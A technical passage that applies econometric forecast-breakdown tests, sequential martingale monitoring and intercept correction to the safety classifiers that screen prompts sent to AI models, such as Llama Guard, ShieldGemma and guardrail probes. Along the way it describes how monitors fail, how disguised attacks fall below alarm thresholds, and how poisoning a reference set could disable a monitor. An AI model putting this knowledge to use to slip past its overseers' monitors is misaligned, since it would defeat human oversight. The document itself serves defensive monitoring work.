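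The overall error rate can also be the wrong loss to test. In the earlier example, where every score fell by 1, the detection rate dropped from 75% to 37% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.04%. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the overall error rate falls from 1.02% to 0.11%, because nearly all the errors were false alarms. A one-sided test for a rise in the error rate would find nothing wrong, although the monitor now misses more than twice as many attacks. An operator should therefore test missed attacks and false alarms separately, or give each missed attack a much larger loss than each false alarm.

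### Why not test the model's parameters?

The older tests in econometrics look for changes in a model's parameters. Gregory Chow's 1960 test splits the data at a known date, fits the model to each part and checks whether the two fits leave much smaller residuals than a single fit. Donald Andrews's 1993 version tries every date within a range and takes the largest result. It needs a higher threshold because trying many dates makes a large result more likely to occur by chance. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. This helps detect temporary changes, which a test for a single break can miss when the data return to their old state.

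These tests can react to a change that doesn't harm the forecasts. Giacomini and Rossi used actual US unemployment figures to simulate an outcome that always depended on unemployment in the same way. A parameter-stability test by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller rejected stability in every simulated sample, because the behaviour of unemployment itself had changed. Giacomini and Rossi's own test correctly found that the forecasts were still reliable. Similarly, a parameter-stability test could react when a monitor receives new topics, even if the monitor classifies them as accurately as the old ones.

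Tests of average loss also tend not to detect small changes in the parameters. If the mean of the outcome moves by 0.1, the mean squared error rises by only 0.01. This helps an operator who wants to know only about changes that matter.

But a test of losses doesn't identify the cause of a breakdown. The shocks may have become more variable, so Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024) warn in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, as Giacomini and Rossi did, that a breakdown is not always a reason to change the model. Similarly, a monitor may make more errors because more of its prompts are ambiguous.

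Giacomini and Rossi suggest looking for causes by regressing the surprise losses on other variables. They found a breakdown in Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation, and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in the Federal Reserve's policy. A monitor's operator could regress the surprise losses on the length, language or topic of each prompt. Parameter tests are useful here too, because the calibration regression described earlier can help to tell threshold failure from ranking failure.

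### When the failure is brief or recent

In the worked example, the test looks for a rise that began with the first audited case. If the error rate rose to 8% only in the last 200 of the 400 cases, the average would be 6.5% and *t* would be 1.11, too low for the test to detect the rise. Casini and Perron describe versions that try many dates and take the largest result, which recovers some of the lost power. But most economic tests of this kind exclude dates near the end of the data, and an operator most needs to find a break in the last few days.

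Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, argues that many failures are too short to detect by comparing two long averages. A model might forecast badly from 2007 to 2012 but well in the years before and after, and averaging over all those years would hide the failure. Casini's test divides the new period into blocks and finds the largest jump in average loss between neighbouring blocks. In simulations, it detects short failures better than Giacomini and Rossi's test, and both tests detect long failures well.

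Attacks on a monitor may last only days, so short blocks suit them, but short blocks need more labels than most operators have. If auditors label 400 cases over ten weeks, each weekly block has 40. At an error rate of 5% they would find two errors a week on average, and at 8% about three, so only a much larger jump would stand out.

Whichever version an operator chooses, the old losses should come from a fixed period. Kreye and Sibbertsen explain that if the reference period moves forward with the data, or keeps growing, its average loss soon approaches the new average and the test can no longer detect a difference. They kept the reference period fixed when they tested forecasts of electricity prices. In Europe the forecasts broke down after the energy crisis that began in 2021, while the results for the United States were mixed.

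### Testing every week

If an operator tests a fresh batch of audited cases every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if the monitor never gets worse. Retesting all the accumulated cases each week only delays the problem. Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White pointed out in 1996 that a test designed to be used once is almost certain to report a break that never happened if it is repeated indefinitely as data accumulate.

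Chu, Stinchcombe and White therefore designed tests for continuous monitoring. One uses the cumulative sum (CUSUM) of a model's errors, which moves away from zero when the errors have a lasting bias. The alarm limit widens as data arrive, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at the chosen level.

A simpler fix is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, which raises the weekly limit for *t* from 1.645 to about 3.1. The test would then miss the decline in the worked example, where *t* is 2.02. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this kind of correction is too conservative when the tests share data, because it ignores the dependence between them. The correction also requires the operator to decide in advance how many tests to run.

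Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use martingales, which describe a gambler's money in a fair game. In a simple version, the operator starts with one imaginary pound and bets before each audit that the monitor has made an error. Each error multiplies the money by 1.6, and each correct verdict multiplies it by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.9684. If the true error rate is 5%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × (0.92/0.95) = 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the money ever reaching £20 to at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises the alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they look and however long they continue.

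The operator would have only £2.24 after 100 audits with eight errors, but about £25 after 400 audits with 32 errors, which is above the £20 needed for an alarm. If errors arrive steadily at 8%, the money passes £20 after about 370 audits, whereas the one-off test would report a breakdown after about 250. In this example, being able to look at any time requires about 120 extra audits.

The size of the bet determines which changes the operator can detect. These multipliers suit a rise to 8%. If the error rate rises only to 6%, the money tends to shrink and an alarm is unlikely. More flexible versions adjust each bet using earlier results.

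The guarantee also assumes that the old error rate is known exactly. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) simulated similar bets on the average scores of four safety classifiers. False-alarm rates were between 0% and 0.8% when the old average was known, but between 1.0% and 4.5% when Leong estimated it from 500 scores. All were below the 5% limit, but estimating the average brought the highest rate close to it.

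*WATCH* (Prinster et al., 2025) applies martingales to a different question, whether a shift is serious enough to warrant an alarm. Standard methods of this type rank each new case among the old ones by how unusual it looks. As long as nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and betting on the ranks makes no money on average. Any shift, harmful or not, can make such bets profitable. *WATCH* first reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones, so that it can adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm only for more serious ones.

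### Watching the scores instead of the errors

Labels arrive slowly, if at all, but a monitor produces a score for every input. Leong tested how quickly changes in those scores become visible for four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller models based on DeBERTa. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish or jailbreaks from public collections.

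The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It uses the KS statistic, which here is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. Earlier, the statistic measured the gap between a model's detection and false-positive rates. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the detector on 50 harmless streams.

The detector succeeded in 86.8% of 800 runs by Leong's strict count, which required it to raise an alarm after the change and none on a matching harmless stream. It eventually raised an alarm on every stream with a change, so all the failures were false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs. The delay ranged from 24 inputs for one DeBERTa model on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

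Leong stresses that the experiment measures how well the detector detects changes in the classifier's scores, not losses in its accuracy. The old prompts were harmless and most of the new ones harmful, so a classifier that recognised the harmful ones would give them higher scores and set off the alarm because it was working. A classifier that gave a new kind of attack the same low scores as harmless prompts would fail completely without setting off the alarm.

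The streams also changed abruptly from one kind of prompt to another, whereas real attacks are mixed into ordinary traffic. In simulations based on one classifier's scores, the KS detector detected the new prompts at least 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of the stream. A CUSUM detector reached that detection rate when they made up only 4%, but took about 930 inputs to detect them. Both shares are far above the earlier example's one harmful prompt in a thousand.

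Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit on a representative sample of the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test on only one classifier, after removing the prompts it scored as unsafe. These included 62% of the creative prompts, so the unfiltered traffic would have looked even less like the original reference. CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another.

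Leong also tried to make the classifiers adapt after an alarm by using conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. To maintain that rate on new inputs, the method reweights old labelled cases by how much they resemble the new ones, much as Cai and colleagues did to find a shared population. This failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each prompt) had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with only a few hundred prompts, old and new cases could easily be separated perfectly. Every old case was therefore rated equally unlike the new ones and got the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect.

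Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of new jailbreaks whose set included the right label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The method failed again with 128 dimensions. These figures may not hold for ordinary traffic, because the old labelled cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, which breaks the method's assumption that only the inputs have changed. Leong didn't test Prinster and colleagues' method, but it also relies on reweighting, so an operator who uses it on large embeddings should check the weights.

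### Can a test tell harmful shifts from harmless ones?

Podkopaev and Ramdas distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones using a measure of risk that the operator chooses, such as the rate of missed attacks. A shift counts as harmful only if it raises that risk too far, so changes in the inputs don't cause an alarm as long as the risk stays low. This method can tell whether a monitor has failed, but it needs labels.

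*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true error with an estimate from a second model. It raises an alarm when the estimated error exceeds a threshold in significantly more cases than before. But the second model may fail on the same new inputs as the first. Afrin and Shihab's proof about unlabelled data also applies to this method, so any guarantee must depend on an assumption about the labels.

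*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a prediction-powered method, which combines many predicted labels with a few true ones. For example, a cheap AI judge might label 10,000 cases, giving an estimated error rate of 6% for the monitor. If auditors label 400 of the same cases and find that the judge's estimate is two percentage points too low, the corrected rate is 8%. This is more precise than using the 400 audits alone if the judge is usually right, and the true labels still remove the judge's average bias if it is often wrong.

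Both methods track the average risk since monitoring began, which makes them slow to detect a late break. If a monitor has an error rate of 5% for its first 10,000 cases and 8% for the next 2,000, the running average is still only 5.5%. An operator could restart the average at regular intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues use a model's confidence to detect harm. They retrain the model to contradict its predictions on a batch of data while still classifying old labelled cases correctly. The model is confident on familiar data, so these goals conflict and its loss on the old cases stays high. It is less sure on unfamiliar data, so the conflict is weaker and the loss falls further. They decide how low a loss is suspicious by repeating the procedure on many batches of normal data. With 100 such batches and a 5% limit, the chance of a false alarm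 on another normal batch is at most about 6%.

The evidence that this detects harm is experimental, because their proof requires a condition that failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. However, the conflict between the two goals weakened under shift on nine of the ten. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover their main results, because they chose one of the settings using data that they knew had shifted. The guarantee also applies to only one batch at a time, so weekly use brings back the problem of repeated testing.

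Nguyen and colleagues worked with models for tabular data, and these models tended to be uncertain about unfamiliar cases. A well-disguised attack may instead make a safety monitor confident that the prompt is harmless, so their method could fail to distinguish a batch of such attacks from normal data.

### Auditing only the alarms

Labels that come only from reviewed alarms give no direct information about missed attacks. The table uses the earlier example of a million harmless prompts and a false-positive rate of 1%. In the second row, attackers disguise their requests, which lowers the mean score of harmful prompts from 3 to 2. In the third row, the monitor works as before but there are half as many attacks.

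| Situation | Attacks | Caught | Missed | Alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 10,750 | 7.0% |
| Attackers disguise their requests | 1,000 | 370 | 630 | 10,370 | 3.6% |
| Half as many attacks | 500 | 375 | 125 | 10,375 | 3.6% |

Someone who reviews only the alarms would see almost the same figures in the last two rows, although the monitor misses five times as many attacks in one as in the other. Reviewing more alarms wouldn't help, because the missed attacks didn't raise any. If the operator uses the share of false alarms as the loss in Giacomini and Rossi's test, the test would report a breakdown in both rows, even though nothing is wrong with the monitor in the third row.

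Random audits of the unflagged prompts would reveal the difference, but slowly. A random sample of 4,000 would contain about one missed attack on average before attackers disguise their requests and two or three afterward, a difference too small to detect reliably in a sample that size.

Auditing prompts that score just below the threshold is much more efficient. About 82,000 harmless prompts score less than one point below it, along with 203 of the 250 missed attacks. A sample of 4,000 from this band would find about ten attacks before the change, 18 if attackers disguise their requests and five if there are half as many attacks. The ratio of missed attacks in the band to caught attacks distinguishes the two explanations. It is about 0.27 before the change and stays the same if attacks halve, but rises to about one if attackers disguise their requests.

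Some missed attacks score below the band. After the change in the second row, about 250 of the 630 missed attacks score more than a point below the threshold, and a better disguise would move more of them there. The operator therefore still needs to audit some low-scoring prompts at random. To estimate the overall rate of missed attacks from both kinds of audit, the operator has to weight each audited case by the number of prompts it represents. They can then use the weighted losses in Giacomini and Rossi's test or a sequential test, with a standard error that allows for the weights.

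## What does intercept correction do for a forecast, and what does it cost?

Intercept correction adds a model's latest forecast error, or an average of recent errors, to its next forecast. If a location shift has moved the outcome to a new level, the correction brings the forecasts to that level without anyone explaining the shift or re-estimating the model. But the latest error also contains random noise, which the correction adds to the next forecast. The correction therefore makes forecasts more accurate after a large shift but less accurate when nothing has changed.

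Forecasters made such adjustments, often called add factors, long before economists had a theory of them. *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) describes them as perhaps the main way forecasters' judgement shapes a model's forecast. *A theory of intercept corrections* (Clements and Hendry, 1998) reports research suggesting that adjustments by the main UK forecasting groups usually improved accuracy. Not every adjustment is a response to a break, though. Some forecasters may simply want to stay close to the consensus or avoid revising their forecasts sharply.

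### Less bias, more noise

Suppose that a model was right until the mean of the outcome moved by δ, and that the shocks are independent with a variance of σ². After the shift, the model's error is δ + ε₁ in one quarter and δ + ε₂ in the next. If the forecaster adds the first error to the second forecast, the second error becomes

(δ + ε₂) − (δ + ε₁) = ε₂ − ε₁.

The shift cancels, so the bias is zero, but the variance is now 2σ². Without the correction, the mean squared error would be δ² + σ². The correction therefore helps when δ² is greater than σ², that is, when the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the shocks.

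In the earlier example, where the mean of *y* moved from 2 to 4 and the shocks had a variance of 1, the correction cuts the mean squared error from 5 to 2. If the mean had moved by only 0.5, the correction would have raised the error from 1.25 to 2. The correction also doubles the error, from 1.25 to 2.5, when the slope doubles and the mean stays the same.

A forecaster can reduce the noise by adding the average of the last *m* errors, which lowers the variance to σ²(1 + 1/*m*) but makes the forecast respond more slowly to a shift. When the outcome has been at its new level for only *k* < *m* quarters, only *k* of the errors in the average contain the shift, so a bias of δ(1 − *k*/*m*) remains. Alternatively, the forecaster can add only half of the last error. The table gives the mean squared error for each method when the mean moves from 2 to 4.

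| Amount added | Before the shift | 1st quarter after | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Last error | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half of last error | 1.25 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Average of last four errors | 1.25 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

No method helps in the first quarter after a shift, because the earlier errors contain no sign of it. When there is no shift, adding half of the last error to the forecast raises the mean squared error by 25%, and so does adding the average of the last four errors. The half correction works sooner than the average, but it leaves half of the bias in place until somebody changes the model.

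Clements and Hendry suggest testing for a break before correcting, which avoids some of the noise that correction adds when nothing has changed. But a test based on one error easily misses a moderate shift. Suppose the forecaster adds the last error only if it is larger than 2 in either direction. When nothing has changed, the mean squared error is 1.26, about the same as with the half correction. After a shift of 2, it is 3.5, compared with 2.25 for the half correction. After a shift of 4, which the test seldom misses, it is 2.2, compared with 5.25 for the half correction.

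### Differencing a fitted model

Differencing means forecasting changes instead of levels. If a forecaster differences a model after fitting it, the result is the same as adding the last error. Suppose the model forecasts *y* as *c* + *bx*. It forecast the latest outcome, *y*₁, from the value *x*₀, and will forecast the next one from *x*₁. Adding the last error gives

(*c* + *bx*₁) + (*y*₁ − *c* − *bx*₀) = *y*₁ + *b*(*x*₁ − *x*₀).

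The right-hand side is the latest outcome plus the change that the slope implies. The constant *c*, which the location shift made wrong, no longer appears.

In the earlier unemployment example, where a fifth of any gap closes each quarter, the rate first rose by 0.6 points and the model then forecast a fall of 0.12 points. Adding the model's last error of 0.6 turns this into a forecast rise of 0.48 points, which matches the actual rise. Differencing the model gives the same forecast, because the last change of 0.6 minus a fifth of itself is 0.48.

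Castle and colleagues prove the same result for systems with many variables. They also stress that the forecaster should keep the fitted model's slopes. A forecaster who repeats the last value avoids the old constant too, but loses the model's information about how the variables move. In a study of UK money holdings, Hendry (2005) likewise attributes the success of differenced models to lower bias, despite some increase in variance.

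### UK output and unemployment

Castle and colleagues tested these methods on the UK growth forecasts for 2008 to 2011 described earlier. In the table, a negative bias means the forecasts were too high.

| Method | Bias, in percentage points | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.13 | 1.65 |
| Autoregression plus last error | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Model with inflation and interest rates | −1.21 | 2.04 |
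| The same model, differenced | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| Repeat the last growth rate | −0.11 | 1.61 |
| Last growth rate plus its last change | −0.03 | 1.16 |
| Average of twelve methods | −0.44 | 1.16 |

The correction helped the autoregression far more than the simple algebra predicts. Before the correction, the squared bias was 1.27 and the variance of the errors around that bias was 1.44, so a correction that doubled the variance should have gained nothing. But the variance fell to 0.95, probably because growth collapsed over several quarters and then recovered, so each error tended to resemble the one before rather than being a constant shift plus independent noise.

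More generally, adding the last error to the forecast multiplies the mean squared error by about 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average product of successive errors divided by their average square. The correction therefore helps when *r* is above 0.5. For a lasting shift with independent shocks, *r* is δ²/(δ² + σ²), so δ² must exceed σ², as before. For the UK autoregression, the improvement implies an *r* of about 0.8.

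Intercept correction made Castle and colleagues' forecasts of the annual unemployment rate less accurate from 2009 to 2014, when there was no evident location shift. Adding the last error raised the root-mean-square error of a vector autoregression from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points. The mean squared error rose in all four models, by between 49% and 104%, compared with the 100% rise derived algebraically for independent errors.

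The exact figures are uncertain because they come from fourteen quarterly forecasts of growth and six annual forecasts of unemployment. But the contrast also appears within the unemployment data. In 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when unemployment did shift, methods that adapt quickly did better than the uncorrected models.

### Correcting by half

Successive forecast errors can be correlated even without a structural break. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) uses this correlation to improve forecasts that average several others. In a 1969 example, the average of two forecasts of airline traffic had a mean squared error of 150, compared with 188 for the better of the two. Successive errors of the average had a correlation of about 0.54. Adding half of each month's error to the next forecast cut the mean squared error to 103, while adding the whole error would have cut it to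 128.

They found that a coefficient of about 0.5 was also a good starting point for the average forecasts of US unemployment, output, industrial production and inflation in a survey of professional forecasters. The benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead and when the latest available error was old. An operator or forecaster who learns the outcomes late therefore gains much less from the correction.

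Correction can also make forecasts worse after a break. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasts whose errors were at first strongly correlated over time, then only weakly. After the change, adding half of the last error raised the mean squared error by 11%. Estimating the best coefficient from all past errors raised it by 21%, because the estimate still reflected the earlier period. When the correlation instead became stronger, the two methods cut the mean squared error by 45% and 38%. The simulated errors always averaged zero, so the results show the effect of persistent errors, not of a location shift.

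### Smoothing, pooling and shorter windows

Smoothed differencing replaces the latest values in the differenced formula with averages over a few quarters. *Robust approaches to forecasting* derives the bias and variance of such devices under location shifts, measurement errors and other problems. As with averaged errors, smoothing reduces noise but slows the response. In the UK growth test, averaging over two quarters gave a root-mean-square error of 1.35. Averaging over four gave 1.80, worse than the uncorrected autoregression, because growth fell and recovered too quickly for the longer average to keep up.

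Pooling averages the forecasts of several models. It works best when a shift pushes their errors in different directions. In the UK test, all twelve methods forecast too much growth on average, so the pooled forecast was less biased than the worst of them but still too high on average.

A forecaster can also re-estimate the model on a shorter window of recent data. Re-estimating only the constant is the same as adding the average error over the window to the forecast. Re-estimating the slopes as well lets them adapt, but adds noise. With a constant and one slope, a window of 20 quarters raises the mean squared error in a stable world from 1 to about 1.1, and the increase is larger for models with more coefficients.

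The best estimation window may include some data from before the break. Suppose the mean shifted by 0.5 four quarters ago. Estimating the constant on those four quarters gives a mean squared error of 1.25, while using eight quarters gives 1.19, because the extra data reduce noise more than they add bias. If the shift were 2, the eight-quarter window would give 2.13, so the forecaster should discard the older data.

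### Step indicators

Step indicators let a model keep its old data and still account for past shifts. Each indicator equals 1 up to a certain date and 0 afterwards. Software tries one for every date and keeps those that matter, which shows when the mean moved and by how much. In the UK growth test, adding indicators cut the autoregression's root-mean-square error from 1.65 to 1.38 but raised the larger model's from 2.04 to 2.62.

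One reason for such failures is that an indicator can describe the wrong kind of change. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) study series whose mean shifts because the effect of past values on current ones has changed. A step indicator captures the new mean but leaves the model with the wrong slope on the previous value. They therefore multiply each selected indicator by the previous value of the series, so that the slope can change on the same date as the mean.

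For UK unemployment, this reduced the root-mean-square error for the years after 2009 from 0.65 to 0.40 percentage points, although the change dated from 1974. For a model of UK wage growth, ordinary step indicators raised the error from 1.89 to 3.36. Also allowing the effect of past inflation to change reduced the error only to 2.59, and a simple autoregression had a lower error of 1.68.

Ignoring old shifts can help a simple model forecast. Castle, Doornik and Hendry explain that unmodelled shifts push the model's estimated dependence on the last value towards 1, which keeps its forecasts close to the latest data, much as an intercept correction would.

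### Shifts at different distances from the forecast

A controlled experiment shows how much the timing of a shift matters. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) generated synthetic monthly series, then made copies that were identical except for one shift in level, three times the typical standard deviation of the series. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS selects a form of exponential smoothing, which moves its estimate of the level by a fraction of each new error, a kind of built-in intercept correction. NHITS is a neural network that takes only the latest 18 months as input.

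The first row gives each method's error without a shift, relative to the error of a seasonal naive forecast on past data. The other rows show how much the shift added to that error.

| Timing of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (total error) | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the forecast | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
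| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

The neural network was the most accurate method when there was no shift, but a shift six months before the forecast raised its error more than it raised the errors of the other two methods. AutoETS had almost fully adapted after six months of data from after the shift, but had hardly adapted after one month. Sprangers and colleagues tested only one size of shift on one family of synthetic series, and didn't apply an explicit intercept correction to any of the methods.

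### A break or a bad figure?

The main danger of intercept correction is that it may treat a single odd observation as a break. Suppose a model forecasts growth as 1 plus half of the last growth rate. Growth has been steady at 2%, so the model forecasts 2%, but the statistics office reports 4%. The model then forecasts 3% for the next quarter. The right adjustment to that forecast depends on what caused the surprise.

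| Cause of the surprise | Best forecast for the next quarter | Right adjustment to the model's 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Location shift: the constant rose from 1 to 3 | 5% | +2 |
| One-off shock: growth really was 4% | 3% | 0 |
| Measurement error: growth was really 2% | 2% | −1 |

Adding the last error of 2 points to the forecast is right only if a location shift caused that error. If the last figure was mismeasured, the correction raises the forecast to 5% when it should fall to 2%, which triples the model's error from 1 point to 3. The forecaster can't yet tell a break from a measurement error, and Castle and colleagues point out that the two require corrections in opposite directions. A forecaster who thought all three causes equally likely should add only a third of a point, the average of +2, −1 and 0.

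Later data help separate the causes. The statistics office may revise the 4% to 2%, or the next few figures may stay high. More frequent data can shorten the wait, and so can knowing about an event that would explain a real break, such as a new law or a war. The UK growth test probably understates the danger, because Castle and colleagues used the figures available in July 2011 throughout. A forecaster in 2008 would have had to correct with earlier, less reliable figures.

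The pandemic shows how hard it can be to tell a lasting shift from a temporary one. When Castle, Doornik and Hendry modelled monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020, their software selected three indicators for single months and four step indicators. The model fitted the lockdowns closely but forecast 2021 and early 2022 very badly. A simple autoregression forecast well despite fitting poorly. Allowing the slope to change didn't solve the problem. They eventually dropped all the steps and kept indicators only for the first months of the pandemic, basing that choice on a separate analysis of its effects on GDP.

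## Which corrections carry over to monitors, and when do they do harm?

Intercept correction adds recent errors to a forecast, but a monitor's operator seldom knows the monitor's recent errors. Versions for monitors therefore use substitutes, such as the scores of harmless prompts, the number of alarms or a small labelled sample. They can repair a shift in level, but changing only the level can't repair a ranking. They do harm when the operator mistakes one kind of shift for another, above all a rise in attacks for a drift in the scores.

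### Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts

The simplest correction is to score a set of harmless prompts again and set

*T* = the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores,

where *T* is the threshold and α the intended false-positive rate. With 1,000 prompts and an α of 1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. This restores the false-positive rate after any shift in the harmless scores. It restores the detection rate too if the harmful scores have moved by the same amount.

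*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested resetting the probe's threshold in nine cases where a developer had updated the language model. Resetting it with 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. When Mistral-7B became a chat model, detection rose from 40% to 79%, but resetting the threshold cut it to 35%. The apparent gain in detection had depended entirely on a higher false-positive rate.

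Intercept correction adds noise to a forecast, even when nothing has changed. Resetting a monitor's threshold adds no extra noise if the new set of prompts is as large as the old one, because the old threshold was just as noisy. An operator can therefore reset it after every model update without first testing for a break. If someone must approve each change, a quick check can show which updates matter. The same study estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores, and flagged a case if the rate had at least doubled or halved. This check flagged 92% of the damaging cases and cleared 90% of the others. A KS test for any change in the scores flagged 97% of the damaging cases but cleared only 54% of the others.

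An operator can use stored prompts to detect a change in the language model, but needs recent prompts to detect a change in the traffic. The backdoor detector in *SpecGuard* gave normal inputs an average score of about 0.68 for news summarisation and 0.83 for school mathematics. *SpecGuard* recommends using representative traffic to set the threshold rather than training a new detector for each task.

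Restoring a monitor's false-positive rate doesn't show that it still detects attacks, so Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring detection separately for each family of attacks after setting the threshold. Labelled failures make a stricter rule possible. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a monitor for robots whose control models turn camera images and instructions into movements. Their method certifies a threshold only if, with high confidence, it keeps false alarms below one limit and early detection above another. Both targets held in every run with a certified threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for other monitors. The guarantee didn't carry over to tasks absent from the calibration data, where the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, though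 the other monitors did worse, at 21% or less.

Recentring a probe's inputs is another way to correct the level, but it can make the probe worse. Many probes subtract from each activation its average over the training prompts, so an operator might recalculate those averages after a model update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, this worked when half of the prompts used were harmful, as in the training data. When the prompts came from simulated live traffic, of which 1% was harmful, the false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times its target, and in eight of nine cases the probe did worse than with no repair.

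In the invented example, harmless scores are around 0 and harmful scores are around 3. A balanced training set therefore averages 1.5, but ordinary traffic averages close to 0. Recentring on ordinary traffic corrects for this difference as if it were drift, which raises every score by about 1.5 and increases the false-positive rate from 1% to about 20%.

### Holding the alarm rate constant

An operator without labels might adjust the threshold to keep the number of alarms steady. This works if all the scores have drifted together and the share of harmful prompts is unchanged, but it is the wrong response if harmful prompts have become more common.

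Suppose harmful prompts rise from 0.1% to 2% of traffic while the scores of each class stay the same. At the old threshold of 2.33, alarms would rise from 1.07% of traffic to 2.48%. To bring them back to 1.07%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 3.05. The table gives the results for a million prompts.

| Situation | Harmful prompts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
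|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at 0.1%, threshold 2.33 | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Harm at 2%, threshold 2.33 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 9,800 | 60% |
| Harm at 2%, threshold 3.05 | 20,000 | 9,600 | 10,400 | 1,100 | 90% |

Detection falls from 75% to 48% as harmful prompts become twenty times as common, so the monitor misses about 42 times as many of them as before. The figures an operator usually sees still look excellent, because the number of alarms is steady and nine in ten are now true.

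If reviewers can handle only about 11,000 alarms, reading the highest-scoring prompts is still the best use of their time. But the operator should then say that it has too few reviewers, rather than call the change a recalibration. If the monitor blocks prompts automatically, the only gain is fewer false alarms.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured the same effect on real probes. The researchers set each new threshold so that it flagged the same share of unlabelled traffic as the old one. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the proportion of harmful prompts that the probes caught fell from about 40% to between 20% and 23% on one dataset, and from about 70% to between 31% and 32% on another. When the harmful share rose to 25%, they caught 4% to 7%. Setting the threshold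 on stored harmless prompts avoids this problem, but an attacker who can slip even a few harmful prompts among them can disable the monitor.

Labelling a sample of alarms would prevent the mistake. After the rise in harm, about 60 of every 100 alarms at the old threshold are true, compared with 7 before. If harm had instead stayed at 0.1% and the harmless scores had risen by 0.35, alarms would also have reached 2.48% of traffic, but only 3 in 100 would have been true. A hundred labels are plenty to distinguish the two cases. Rescoring the stored harmless prompts also helps. If 1% of them still exceed the threshold, the monitor itself hasn't drifted, and the extra alarms come from new attacks or new harmless topics.

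To reset the threshold on recent traffic, an operator first has to remove the harmful prompts. Only the highest-scoring prompts need labels, because the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless ones. Among 1,000 recent prompts, 2% of them harmful, about 15 harmful and 10 harmless prompts score above 2.33. A reviewer who works down from the highest score will therefore reach the tenth harmless prompt after about 25 labels, and the new threshold goes just below that prompt's score. This assumes that the reviewer can recognise disguised attacks among the high-scoring prompts.

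### Adjusting for a changed rate of harm

When harm becomes more common and nothing else changes, only the constant in a monitor's log-odds needs correcting. If harm's share of traffic moves from π₀ to π₁, the correction adds log(π₁/(1 − π₁)) − log(π₀/(1 − π₀)) to the log-odds of every prompt. A rise from 0.1% to 2% adds 3.0, so a prompt that the monitor rated 5% likely to be harmful is really 52% likely.

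This moves the threshold in the opposite direction from the constant-alarm rule. At the old rate of harm, a score of 2.33 meant a 1.2% probability of harm. If the operator considers every prompt with at least that probability worth checking, the threshold should now fall to 1.32. The monitor would then catch 95% of harmful prompts but also flag 9% of harmless ones, and alarms would rise to 11% of traffic.

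The formula requires the new rate of harm, which statisticians can estimate without labels if each class still looks the same. Marco Saerens and colleagues published one method in 2002. It adjusts each recent prompt's probability using a guess at the new rate, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess settles. Zachary Lipton and colleagues later developed a method that works from a classifier's verdicts. With two classes, it amounts to

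π₁ = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

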